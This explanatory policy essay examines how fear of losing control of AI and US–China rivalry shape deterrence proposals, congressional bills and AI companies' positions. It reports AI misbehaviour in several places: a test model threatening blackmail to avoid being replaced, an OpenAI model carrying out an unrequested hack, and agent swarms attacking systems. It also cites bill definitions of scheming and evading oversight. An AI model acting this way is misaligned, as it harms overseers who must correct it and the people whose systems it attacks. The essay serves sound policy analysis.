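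But fear of domination depends on the gap between two countries' AI, while fear of losing control depends on how powerful anyone's AI becomes. If the United States and China kept pace with each other, with neither far ahead, neither would have reason to attack out of fear of domination. Both could still lose control of their systems, even if neither had sought dominance.

In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the proposal suggested that stealing a rival's model is arguably a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. Such a theft would reassure a government that feared only domination, but it should alarm one that feared loss of control, since two governments would then be running the same dangerous system.

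A state's beliefs about loss of control also affect how it treats its own projects. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack American projects would also limit its own in return for an American slowdown. This is likely if China fears superintelligence in general. If it fears only an American one, it would rather slow the United States down while continuing its own projects, and Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate in response.

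People have proposed attacks on data centres for different reasons. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI, whose members should be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike. The moratorium would have bound the attackers as well. In September 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged the United States to prepare for the possibility that China would reach AGI first. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, his options included military strikes on Chinese data centres. Unlike the moratorium, his aim requires no restraint from American developers. MAIM falls between these proposals, because it subjects every country to the same threat but leaves each one to police the others.

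The shared-threat framing may be most useful to a government that wants to give way. American hawks would object to any slowdown that looked like submission to Chinese threats. Delaney suggests that Washington could say, sincerely or not, that it had slowed down because of its own safety concerns.

Whether the United States *should* give way depends on both fears. Delaney compares a joint slowdown, which gives researchers more time to learn how to control superintelligence, with an American race, which would leave the United States in charge if it went well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of keeping control is 80% after a slowdown and 50% after a race, and that Americans value a future shared with China 70% as much as one they lead. The slowdown is then worth 0.56 and the race 0.5. But if MAIM carries more than about an 11% chance of nuclear war, and that outcome is valued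 at zero, the race is worth more. People who agree on the chances of losing control and of nuclear war could still disagree about whether to slow down or race if they differ on how bad it would be to share the future with China.

### Can a country compete and stay exposed?

The competitiveness pillar is compatible with deterrence if it means keeping up. Countries with similar AI have less reason to fear sudden domination, and Mazarr's alternative also includes staying close to the front. If competitiveness means reaching superintelligence first, the lead that reassures Washington would provoke Beijing, which defeats the purpose of deterrence.

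Export controls can have this effect too. They slow Chinese projects, which leaves China less able to build AI it can't control, but they also widen the American lead. Delaney notes that a shortage of computing power might keep China behind even if it stole American models. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. By the same reasoning, strict controls could make China more dangerous even as they weaken it.

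Nonproliferation requires laboratories secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but MAIM works only if a rival state can still spy on those laboratories and disrupt them. Delaney therefore advises those who prefer MAIM to an American race not to seek the highest level of cybersecurity. A laboratory might keep out criminals and still be open to the best intelligence services, but if one of those services stole a model, it could leak again.

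*Against racing to AGI* favours mutual deterrence over a race because each side slows down along with its rival. But if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. Companies want to protect their models from thieves and governments want to protect them from enemies, so AI projects will probably become harder to sabotage unless someone deliberately prevents it. An American president who wanted to preserve MAIM would have to ask companies to leave some of their most valuable work open to Chinese attack, and opponents in Congress could use the strategy's own competitiveness pillar to argue against it.

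## What happens when US bills address loss of control and China together?

Since 2024, members of Congress have written several bills that address both dangerous AI and foreign adversaries. Some would let officials test private companies' models, fine the companies or stop a release, but none of those had become law by early December 2026. Congress did pass a defence act with a section that orders Pentagon officials to study AGI and plan for it.

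### Safety review in the name of dominance

On 19 December 2024 two Republican senators, two Democrats and an independent introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Despite its title, most of the bill is about safety. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, which would have worked like this:

1. A developer trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and wants to release it in the United States.
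2. The developer runs a test that the office has designed and sends in the results.
3. The office may open a review, which it must finish within 90 days.
4. If the developer has not done enough about the risks, the office may forbid the release.
5. Anyone who knowingly releases a forbidden model faces up to ten years in prison.

The office could have required tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, so it could not have made a company test whether a model deceived its developers or resisted shutdown. The nearest thing to a duty on loss of control was a study of "unforeseen challenges and new risks" every two years. Cyber tests might have caught some of the risk of losing control, because an AI system would probably need hacking skills to escape, but they would have measured those skills and not the system's tendency to use them against its developers.

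Some supporters described the bill more broadly than its text allows. MacKenzie wrote in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), that the bill would guard against both "misuse and misalignment". The sponsors' announcement from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, more accurately listed only the five kinds of risk.

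The rivalry framing appears in both the bill's statement of aims and the duties it would have imposed. The statement called for American industry to "maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries". Chip sellers and cloud companies would have had to check who their foreign customers were, and developers would have had to protect their models from theft. Breaking any of the bill's rules, whether on tests or on customers, would have carried a fine of up to $1 million a day. The bill therefore addressed both catastrophe and competition, but it treated catastrophe mostly as a weapon in the wrong hands.

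The bill expired when that Congress ended about two weeks later. Lawmakers hardly had time to vote on it, so its failure doesn't show whether the word "dominance" wins votes.

### A bill about loss of control that barely mentions adversaries

In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for models above the same computing threshold. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. A developer that refused, or released a model without taking part, would pay at least $1 million a day.

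The programme would look for "adverse AI incidents", starting with loss of control. Under the bill's definition, an AI system is in a loss-of-control scenario if it does any of the following:

- acts against its instructions or programming
- breaks its operators' rules
- changes its safety constraints without permission
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals its makers did not intend
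- undermines oversight or shutdown
- behaves unpredictably in some other way that harms humanity

This standard covers much more than cases where people can't stop or correct a system. A chatbot that writes 300 words when a user asked for 200 has arguably acted against its instructions. Almost every model would produce such "incidents", and officials would have to decide which ones mattered. The bill separately lists "scheming", which covers a system that hides its abilities or goals.

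The bill mentions foreign adversaries only as groups that, like terrorists, might turn AI into a weapon. It doesn't name China, but refers to a federal list of adversaries that includes it. The bill mentions humanity several times. It would require the Energy Department to assess whether AI could "pose existential threats to humanity" and suggest ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Nationalization could fit either framing, since a government might take over AI companies to slow them down or to beat China.

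A large weakness of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is that it would have models tested for loss of control but let a company release one however badly it did, as long as the company had taken part. The Dominance Act would have let officials block a model but not test it for loss of control. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argues that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's duty to provide information, backed by such a heavy fine, would still amount to regulation and would lead to more. Further regulation seems likely, because the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days.

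The second weakness is money, because the bill provides none.

Hawley had already shown that he was tough on China by introducing the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists among restrictions on developers, so he did not need to put much about China into the Risk Evaluation Act. His record may protect him as Nixon's anti-communism did, whatever a particular bill contains. But it had not got the Risk Evaluation Act a vote. The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day he introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) records no later action.

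### What survived into law

Senator Mike Rounds proposed a smaller step in July 2025. His *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* bill would have made senior Pentagon officials study AGI. The bill never got beyond the Armed Services Committee on its own, but much of its wording reappeared in the House–Senate compromise on the annual defence act and in the final version, which became law on 18 December 2025. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes the compromise, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) reproduces the final text.

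Section 1535 contains more about human control than Rounds's bill did, so lawmakers do not always cut safety provisions while keeping those on China. Rounds had asked for "ethical and policy guardrails" on the Pentagon's use of AGI. The final text adds technical guardrails, a policy on "risk mitigation", and an assessment of how people could override AI. It also keeps the duties to study adversaries' progress towards AGI and plan defences, though neither version names China.

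Section 1535 also omits an earlier suggestion that the Pentagon pay for AGI with loans, purchase commitments or other new kinds of funding, and an earlier definition of AGI as AI that could match or exceed people at most mental tasks. The committee got a vaguer name, the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", and the section uses the term AGI without defining it, which leaves officials free to decide how much of their work the term covers.

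The new safety language is weak, however. The guardrails should keep "appropriate" human decision-making "to the extent practical", and the clause on overriding AI covers military commanders, not the companies that build the models. The section has no penalties and expires at the end of 2027. The committee's report is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part.

| | Dominance Act (2024) | Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Section 1535 (2025) |
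|---|---|---|---|
| Stated concern about catastrophe | Extreme risks to Americans from weapons and cyberattacks | Risks to the public, including existential threats to humanity | Risks from the Pentagon's own use of advanced AI |
| Stated concern about rivals | Keeping an advantage over adversaries | Economic competitiveness; AI as a weapon for adversaries | Adversaries' pursuit and use of AGI |
| Duties on loss of control | None directly; a study of new risks | Tests for loss of control and scheming; options for superintelligence | A strategy that covers human override |
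| Duties on rivals | Checks on foreign customers; protection of models | Tests for use as a weapon | Assessments of adversaries; plans for defence |
| Money | $50 million | None | None in the section |
| First deadlines | Office in 180 days; main rules in a year | Programme in 90 days; plan in 360 | Committee by April 2026; report by January 2027 |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison | At least $1 million a day | None |
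| Outcome | Expired | No vote | Law until the end of 2027 |

Other parts of the same defence act are firmer about China. According to Legis1, section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using AI from China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, with some exceptions, and names the Chinese company DeepSeek. Section 6604 tells the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems. For AGI, the act only sets up a committee. This may be partly because a product is easy to ban, while nobody yet knows what rule would keep an AGI under military control. The act also contains some general safety work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, section 1533 creates a team to set testing and security standards for the Pentagon's AI models, wherever they come from.

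### Chip bills have trouble too

Language about China does not seem to be enough to pass a law, since bills on chip exports alone have done only slightly better than the safety bills.

In 2025 the Senate's version of the defence act included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final act. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China. This was only a committee vote, but the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had not got that far.

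The dispute then moved to the 2027 defence act. By mid-October 2026 the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). AI was a main subject of the China measures in both, The Star reported in *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026). A month later the former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt was still campaigning against chip restrictions. His *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) called for an act that would protect American technology without harming the chip industry.

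The rivalry framing doesn't even settle whether to sell chips to China. One hawk can argue that selling them arms a rival, while another argues that losing the Chinese market weakens the American companies that have to beat it. The deletion of the GAIN AI Act also makes it harder to attribute every deleted safety clause to rivalry with China, because clauses that cost companies money tend to have trouble in Congress, including the ones aimed at China.

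### Both dangers before the China committee

On 25 June 2025 the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and its head of policy at the time, testified that the United States could win the race to powerful AI, but that winning was "necessary but not sufficient" because "we have to get safety right" (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*).

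Clark's example was an experiment on Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model. The researchers made the model an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails implying that an executive would soon replace it and that this executive was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair to try to avoid being replaced. Clark said that models from every major AI laboratory did similar things in tests, and that nobody had yet seen this behavior outside tests. He then told the committee that this was a kind of risk "we can manage at home, but can't manage it in China."

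This sentence joins the two threats, but the experiment supports only half of it. If models from every major laboratory behave this way, the danger comes from how people currently build AI, not where they build it. Clark did have evidence of a difference in safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 refused 4 of 24 worrying questions about biological weapons, while two Claude models refused 13 and 12. But those figures are about misuse, and a model that refuses such questions can still resist shutdown. Clark also wrote that some risks are hard to test for, which makes it less certain that anyone can manage them at home.

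His first recommendation was to strengthen export controls. He also wanted the government to adopt AI faster and to get better at testing models, both for national security risks and for behaviour like the blackmail. The testing is a real safety measure, and he proposed it to a committee that had met to discuss beating China. But the testing was voluntary, and under its existing agreement with government testers, Anthropic kept "full autonomy over when and whether to release" its models.

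Seth Moulton, a Democrat, asked in a written follow-up which international norms on military AI should be non-negotiable and how the United States could establish them. In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) recommended human oversight of high-risk decisions and standards for testing. He suggested that Congress strengthen export controls, speed up security agencies' adoption of AI, and give the government's testing centre permanent legal authority. He did not propose talks with China, but he said that export controls would improve America's bargaining position and that a well-funded export agency could "verify future agreements."

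Haley Stevens, another Democrat, asked how to get foreign models tested for safety before they spread. Clark again recommended government testing, and also denying DeepSeek the computing power it would need to overtake American companies. Chip controls came up in answers about norms, safety and competition. This is partly because a committee on China will naturally ask for measures against China. Still, following all of Clark's advice would have meant restricting Chinese developers by law while letting American ones decide for themselves when a model was safe enough.

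### The bills of 2026

The warnings became more concrete in 2026. In July, after an OpenAI model carried out a hack on its own, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their products might threaten human existence. Hawley and Blumenthal then pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

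Most of the proposals under discussion that month started from catastrophe or loss of control, with China in the background:

- **The Frontier Act**, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would make large developers publish safety plans that cover "catastrophic risk". It would also override state laws on AI development for three years.
- **A draft under negotiation in the Senate** would give developers a legal duty to take reasonable steps against harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, added that the draft would override state laws.
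- **A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar** would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, as Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) reported.

Trahan wanted her bill to put AI safety oversight in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus." ARI and other organisations likewise based their case on the danger to humanity when they asked the Senate on 16 September for binding standards. Their letter (ARI, 2026) mentions national security and America's lead in innovation but makes no argument about China.

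China still came up as an argument against restricting AI. On 15 September House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He also thought that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves. President Trump called the danger a "hoax". Neither man combined the two threats, because neither took the threat to humanity seriously.

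On 10 September, senators hoped to introduce a bipartisan AI safety bill the following week (Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). By 29 September, the Senate talks had stalled (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November, members of both parties formed a caucus to write AI safety legislation (Wheatley (2026), in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*), but most of that work will fall to the Congress that meets in January 2027.

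### Does mentioning China win votes or lose them?

People who put China into safety bills hope to win over members of Congress who dislike regulation but will vote for national security. Section 1535 is the best evidence that this can work. Its clauses on human control became law alongside clauses on adversaries, as part of the annual defence act. But members didn't have to vote on section 1535 separately, and it requires only planning.

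The opposite worry is that competition with China becomes a reason to drop the safety rules. For example, the Dominance Act's 90-day review could give a Chinese company three months to catch up. A sponsor who had justified the bill by the need to stay ahead of China would find that objection hard to dismiss.

Leaving China out wouldn't remove the objection, though. Johnson raised it in a debate about human extinction, which his opponents had started without framing the issue as a rivalry. A sponsor might do better to prepare an answer than to hope the subject won't come up.

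Congress might well have failed to pass a safety law in the autumn of 2026 even if China had no AI industry, because there were plenty of other obstacles. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. John Barrasso, a Republican leader in the Senate, pointed to the short timetable and other priorities.

The China argument is weak against measures that address both threats, such as protecting models from theft, and against a test that runs while a company prepares its release. It is much stronger against a pause, and section 1535 offers no evidence that language about China could help pass one.

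Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the Sanders–Casar bill would make officials seek international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some critics opposed a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, wanted an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Such an agreement would answer Johnson's objection if China accepted it and inspectors could check that China complied. But the Sanders–Casar bill would start the American pause whether or not China had agreed.

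## Why do AI companies warn of catastrophe and also urge beating China?

Members of Congress who cited China to argue against safety rules in 2026 mostly dismissed the danger to humanity. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI say they take both threats seriously. They have warned that people could lose control of AI and also urged the United States to stay ahead of China. Anthropic, which has explained the connection most fully, argues that a lead for democracies would allow time to make AI safe.

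### How the race story reached Washington

Technology companies used competition with China as an argument before most officials had heard of AGI. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in April 2018 about Facebook's handling of personal data, a photographer captured his notes. If senators asked about breaking up the company, he planned to answer that this would strengthen Chinese companies. Later that year, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose report mentioned China hundreds of times. Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, chaired the commission, and the other commissioners included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google.

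After the release of ChatGPT, Washington also took up ideas described in Transformer's reporting, including "fast takeoffs" and "decisive strategic advantage". These terms were familiar from writing about the dangers of superintelligence, notably Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. People who wanted to win a race could use them without adopting the warning. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that fears of AI killing people were mistaken and that the greatest risk of AI was China achieving global dominance in it. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI worked for the Pentagon, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI war". Two months later he co-wrote the MAIM proposal.

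All these people had money at stake, though that doesn't make them wrong about China.

### Anthropic's case for a lead

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an early version of the company's case in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), which is mostly about the good that AI could do. Although he said he also worried about AI's risks, he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, scale up AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the technology's benefits with countries that supported the coalition.

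In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI to surpass almost all people at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips. If China could get that many, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might put more of it to military use. If China couldn't, the United States and its allies would be ahead, perhaps only for a while. His argument was about rivalry with China, and the essay contains very little about losing control of AI.

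Amodei connected the two threats more clearly at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. On a panel with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, he said he would like more time to prepare for AGI, but that American companies could not slow down while geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. He said an enforceable agreement with those adversaries would be very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling China the chips, he said, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work that out.

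Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from the same month, made this into a general argument:

1. If democracies slow down while China is close behind, China takes the lead.
2. China is short of advanced chips, and democracies control most of the supply.
3. Withholding chips therefore slows China without slowing anyone else.
4. Democracies can spend the extra time on building AI more carefully, under common rules that stop one company from gaining by cutting corners.

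He also thought the timing favoured it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported his view that China was several years behind in mass-producing frontier chips, and that the "critical period" for very powerful AI would probably fall within those years.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In the one Anthropic wants, the United States tightens export controls, stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, and speeds up the use of AI in democracies, which could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, the United States fails to act, and Chinese companies catch up with American ones or even overtake them. Anthropic said the United States was "at least several months" ahead at the time.

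The paper gives two reasons why a lead over China would help safety. First, if Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. Second, Chinese developers have been less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures, like those in Jack Clark's testimony to Congress, measure misuse rather than loss of control.

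Anthropic said its policy goal was "creating and maintaining" a lead. That is hard to reconcile with the fourth step of Amodei's argument, because a country that uses up its lead by being cautious hasn't maintained it. The paper also expresses less certainty about winning than much of the talk in Washington. It objects to the word "race" because there may be no finish line at which one side wins for good.

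In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also called for binding safety rules. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model's release. The Senate bills of 2024 and 2025 had not combined tests for loss of control with a power to block release.

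On China, the essay returned to the coalition Amodei had proposed in 2024. Its members would coordinate their safety rules, share chips freely and deny them to adversaries. Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He hoped that every country would eventually join, but the rules against losing control of AI would not cover China, the main competitor, until it met the coalition's standards.

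### OpenAI's changes of emphasis

OpenAI's position has changed more. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that he favoured creating an agency to license the most powerful models. In a Washington Post op-ed in July 2024, he wrote that either a coalition led by the United States or authoritarian governments would control the future of AI, and that there was no third option. He called for better security, more data centres and clearer export rules. He also proposed new international arrangements on safety, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which he wrote would require talking to China.

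In March 2025, OpenAI sent the Trump administration suggestions for a national AI Action Plan. It warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and said little about losing control of AI. It asked for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train models on copyrighted material, and said the AI race would effectively be over without that right. Newspapers and authors were then suing OpenAI over copyright, so the right would have been valuable to it even if China had no AI companies.

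By September 2026 Altman was talking about safety again. He told employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. When Amodei called for a slowdown a few days later, Altman agreed publicly that "we need to pace the frontier", in a post that Reece (2026) reproduced in *Pacing the frontier*. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he accepted the shift towards safety would have drawbacks, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American companies. According to 凤凰网's Chinese report, *奥特曼：控制AI开发不等于停止 美国竞争压力再大也不能鲁莽行事* (2026), he wrote that no amount of competitive pressure excused the United States for being reckless or for letting AI's abilities outrun the means of aligning and monitoring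 it. He also said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that companies needed Washington's help with international coordination.

These shifts follow the mood in Washington fairly closely. Senators were interested in licensing in 2023, the new administration wanted dominance in 2025, and the public was alarmed in September 2026. But the evidence had also changed. One of OpenAI's models had carried out a hack in July 2026, which would give any company a reason to reconsider.

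### Other companies

Meta used the threat from China to argue for releasing model weights to everyone, which Anthropic considers dangerous because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. In an open letter in July 2024, Zuckerberg argued that China would probably steal closed models anyway, since a model fits on a thumb drive, while secrecy would keep them from American start-ups and universities. He thought it unrealistic to expect a lead of several years. If he was right about theft, Anthropic's lead could disappear before anyone had used it for safety.

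Elon Musk signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Both men backed Amodei's slowdown within a day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down. Nvidia sells AI chips, so a slowdown and stricter export controls would both cost it money.

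### Slowing by the size of the lead

Some of the pressure to slow down came from within the industry. In July 2026, AI workers signed a petition for international coordination. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He was also worried that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

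His plan had three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators roughly the access its employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Governments would help, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

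*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes Amodei's essay as allowing democracies to slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. If they slowed down more than that, Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei wrote that those projects would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that if they avoided those risks they could dominate democracies militarily. He also asked the US government to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

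Bauschard sees a contradiction here because, in his reading, Amodei fears that AI will escape human control but assumes, when discussing China, that it will obey the Chinese government. This isn't quite fair, because Amodei mentions both possibilities. The phrase "carefully preventing" is harder to defend, because Amodei says in the same essay that incidents like OpenAI's, though less serious, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

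Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but in November he wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, they would need a longer lead or an agreement with China to get the time he wants. Export controls might lengthen the lead, but *2028* set a lead of 12 to 24 months as a goal for 2028, and the dangerous swarm Amodei described could arrive in 2027.

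In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that a week later he said he would support a pause if it came with a verifiable freeze that included China. He therefore seems to object mainly to a pause that excludes China.

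The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would seek an agreement with China first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Under this proposal, American companies would resume research only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

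Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei believes that with the right choices the risks can become "very small", and Lifland takes him to mean that a slowdown in the US alone might be enough. Lifland thinks the safety work would take many years, more time than any American lead could provide. If Lifland is right, Amodei's strategy can't work without China's cooperation, however well the export controls work.

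### What the slowdowns cost

In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, when it learns from an enormous amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

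The AI Futures Project estimated how long these measures would delay more powerful AI. All the figures are medians and are very uncertain.

| Measure | Status | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Adopted by Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| A 14-day wait for each new model | Adopted by Anthropic as an experiment | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks. Nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
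| A 60–90 day wait for each new model | Proposed as a law | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months. Nearly all white-collar work: 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay shrinks to two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues, and the delayed run can use whatever the researchers learn in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this shorter delay. The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that developers keep to it throughout the period when AI is rapidly improving itself, which Anthropic has not promised to do.

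Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It could well matter to Anthropic's position against OpenAI. It matters much less against China, because two or three days is under 2% of a six-month lead. The delay is a real example of a company holding back out of caution, but it is little evidence of whether anyone would give up part of the American lead.

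Anthropic also made a sacrifice by moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work, as a commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out. Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Investors had been more nervous in September, when shares in SoftBank, a major OpenAI investor, fell 13% on the first trading day after Amodei, Musk and Altman had all called for slower progress.

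### Why would a company say both?

The most cynical explanation is that both messages serve the companies' financial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when it asked everyone to slow down, and that it was about to sell shares to the public. Limits agreed then could help it keep its lead. In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), the Tsinghua University researcher Xiao Qian observed that export controls hold back the Chinese companies whose cheap open models compete with Anthropic's. Warnings of catastrophe can also be good advertising, since they imply that the product is powerful. A pause would have been convenient for OpenAI too, because it was so short of computing power in September that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

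In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine. But he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf also doubts the comparison between Anthropic's independent evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks, because bank supervisors can rely on the threat of government penalties.

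The companies have answered some of these criticisms. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and that critics have accused it of "regulatory capture", or using regulation to protect itself from competitors. By November he wanted a law that would require all frontier companies to give evaluators access and let the government block dangerous models, even before release. If Congress passed it, such a law would meet Karpf's point about penalties. Amodei also rejects the view that AI has a public relations problem, and says that people are worried because the risks are real. OpenAI postponed its share sale until after 2026, and Altman gave safety as a reason.

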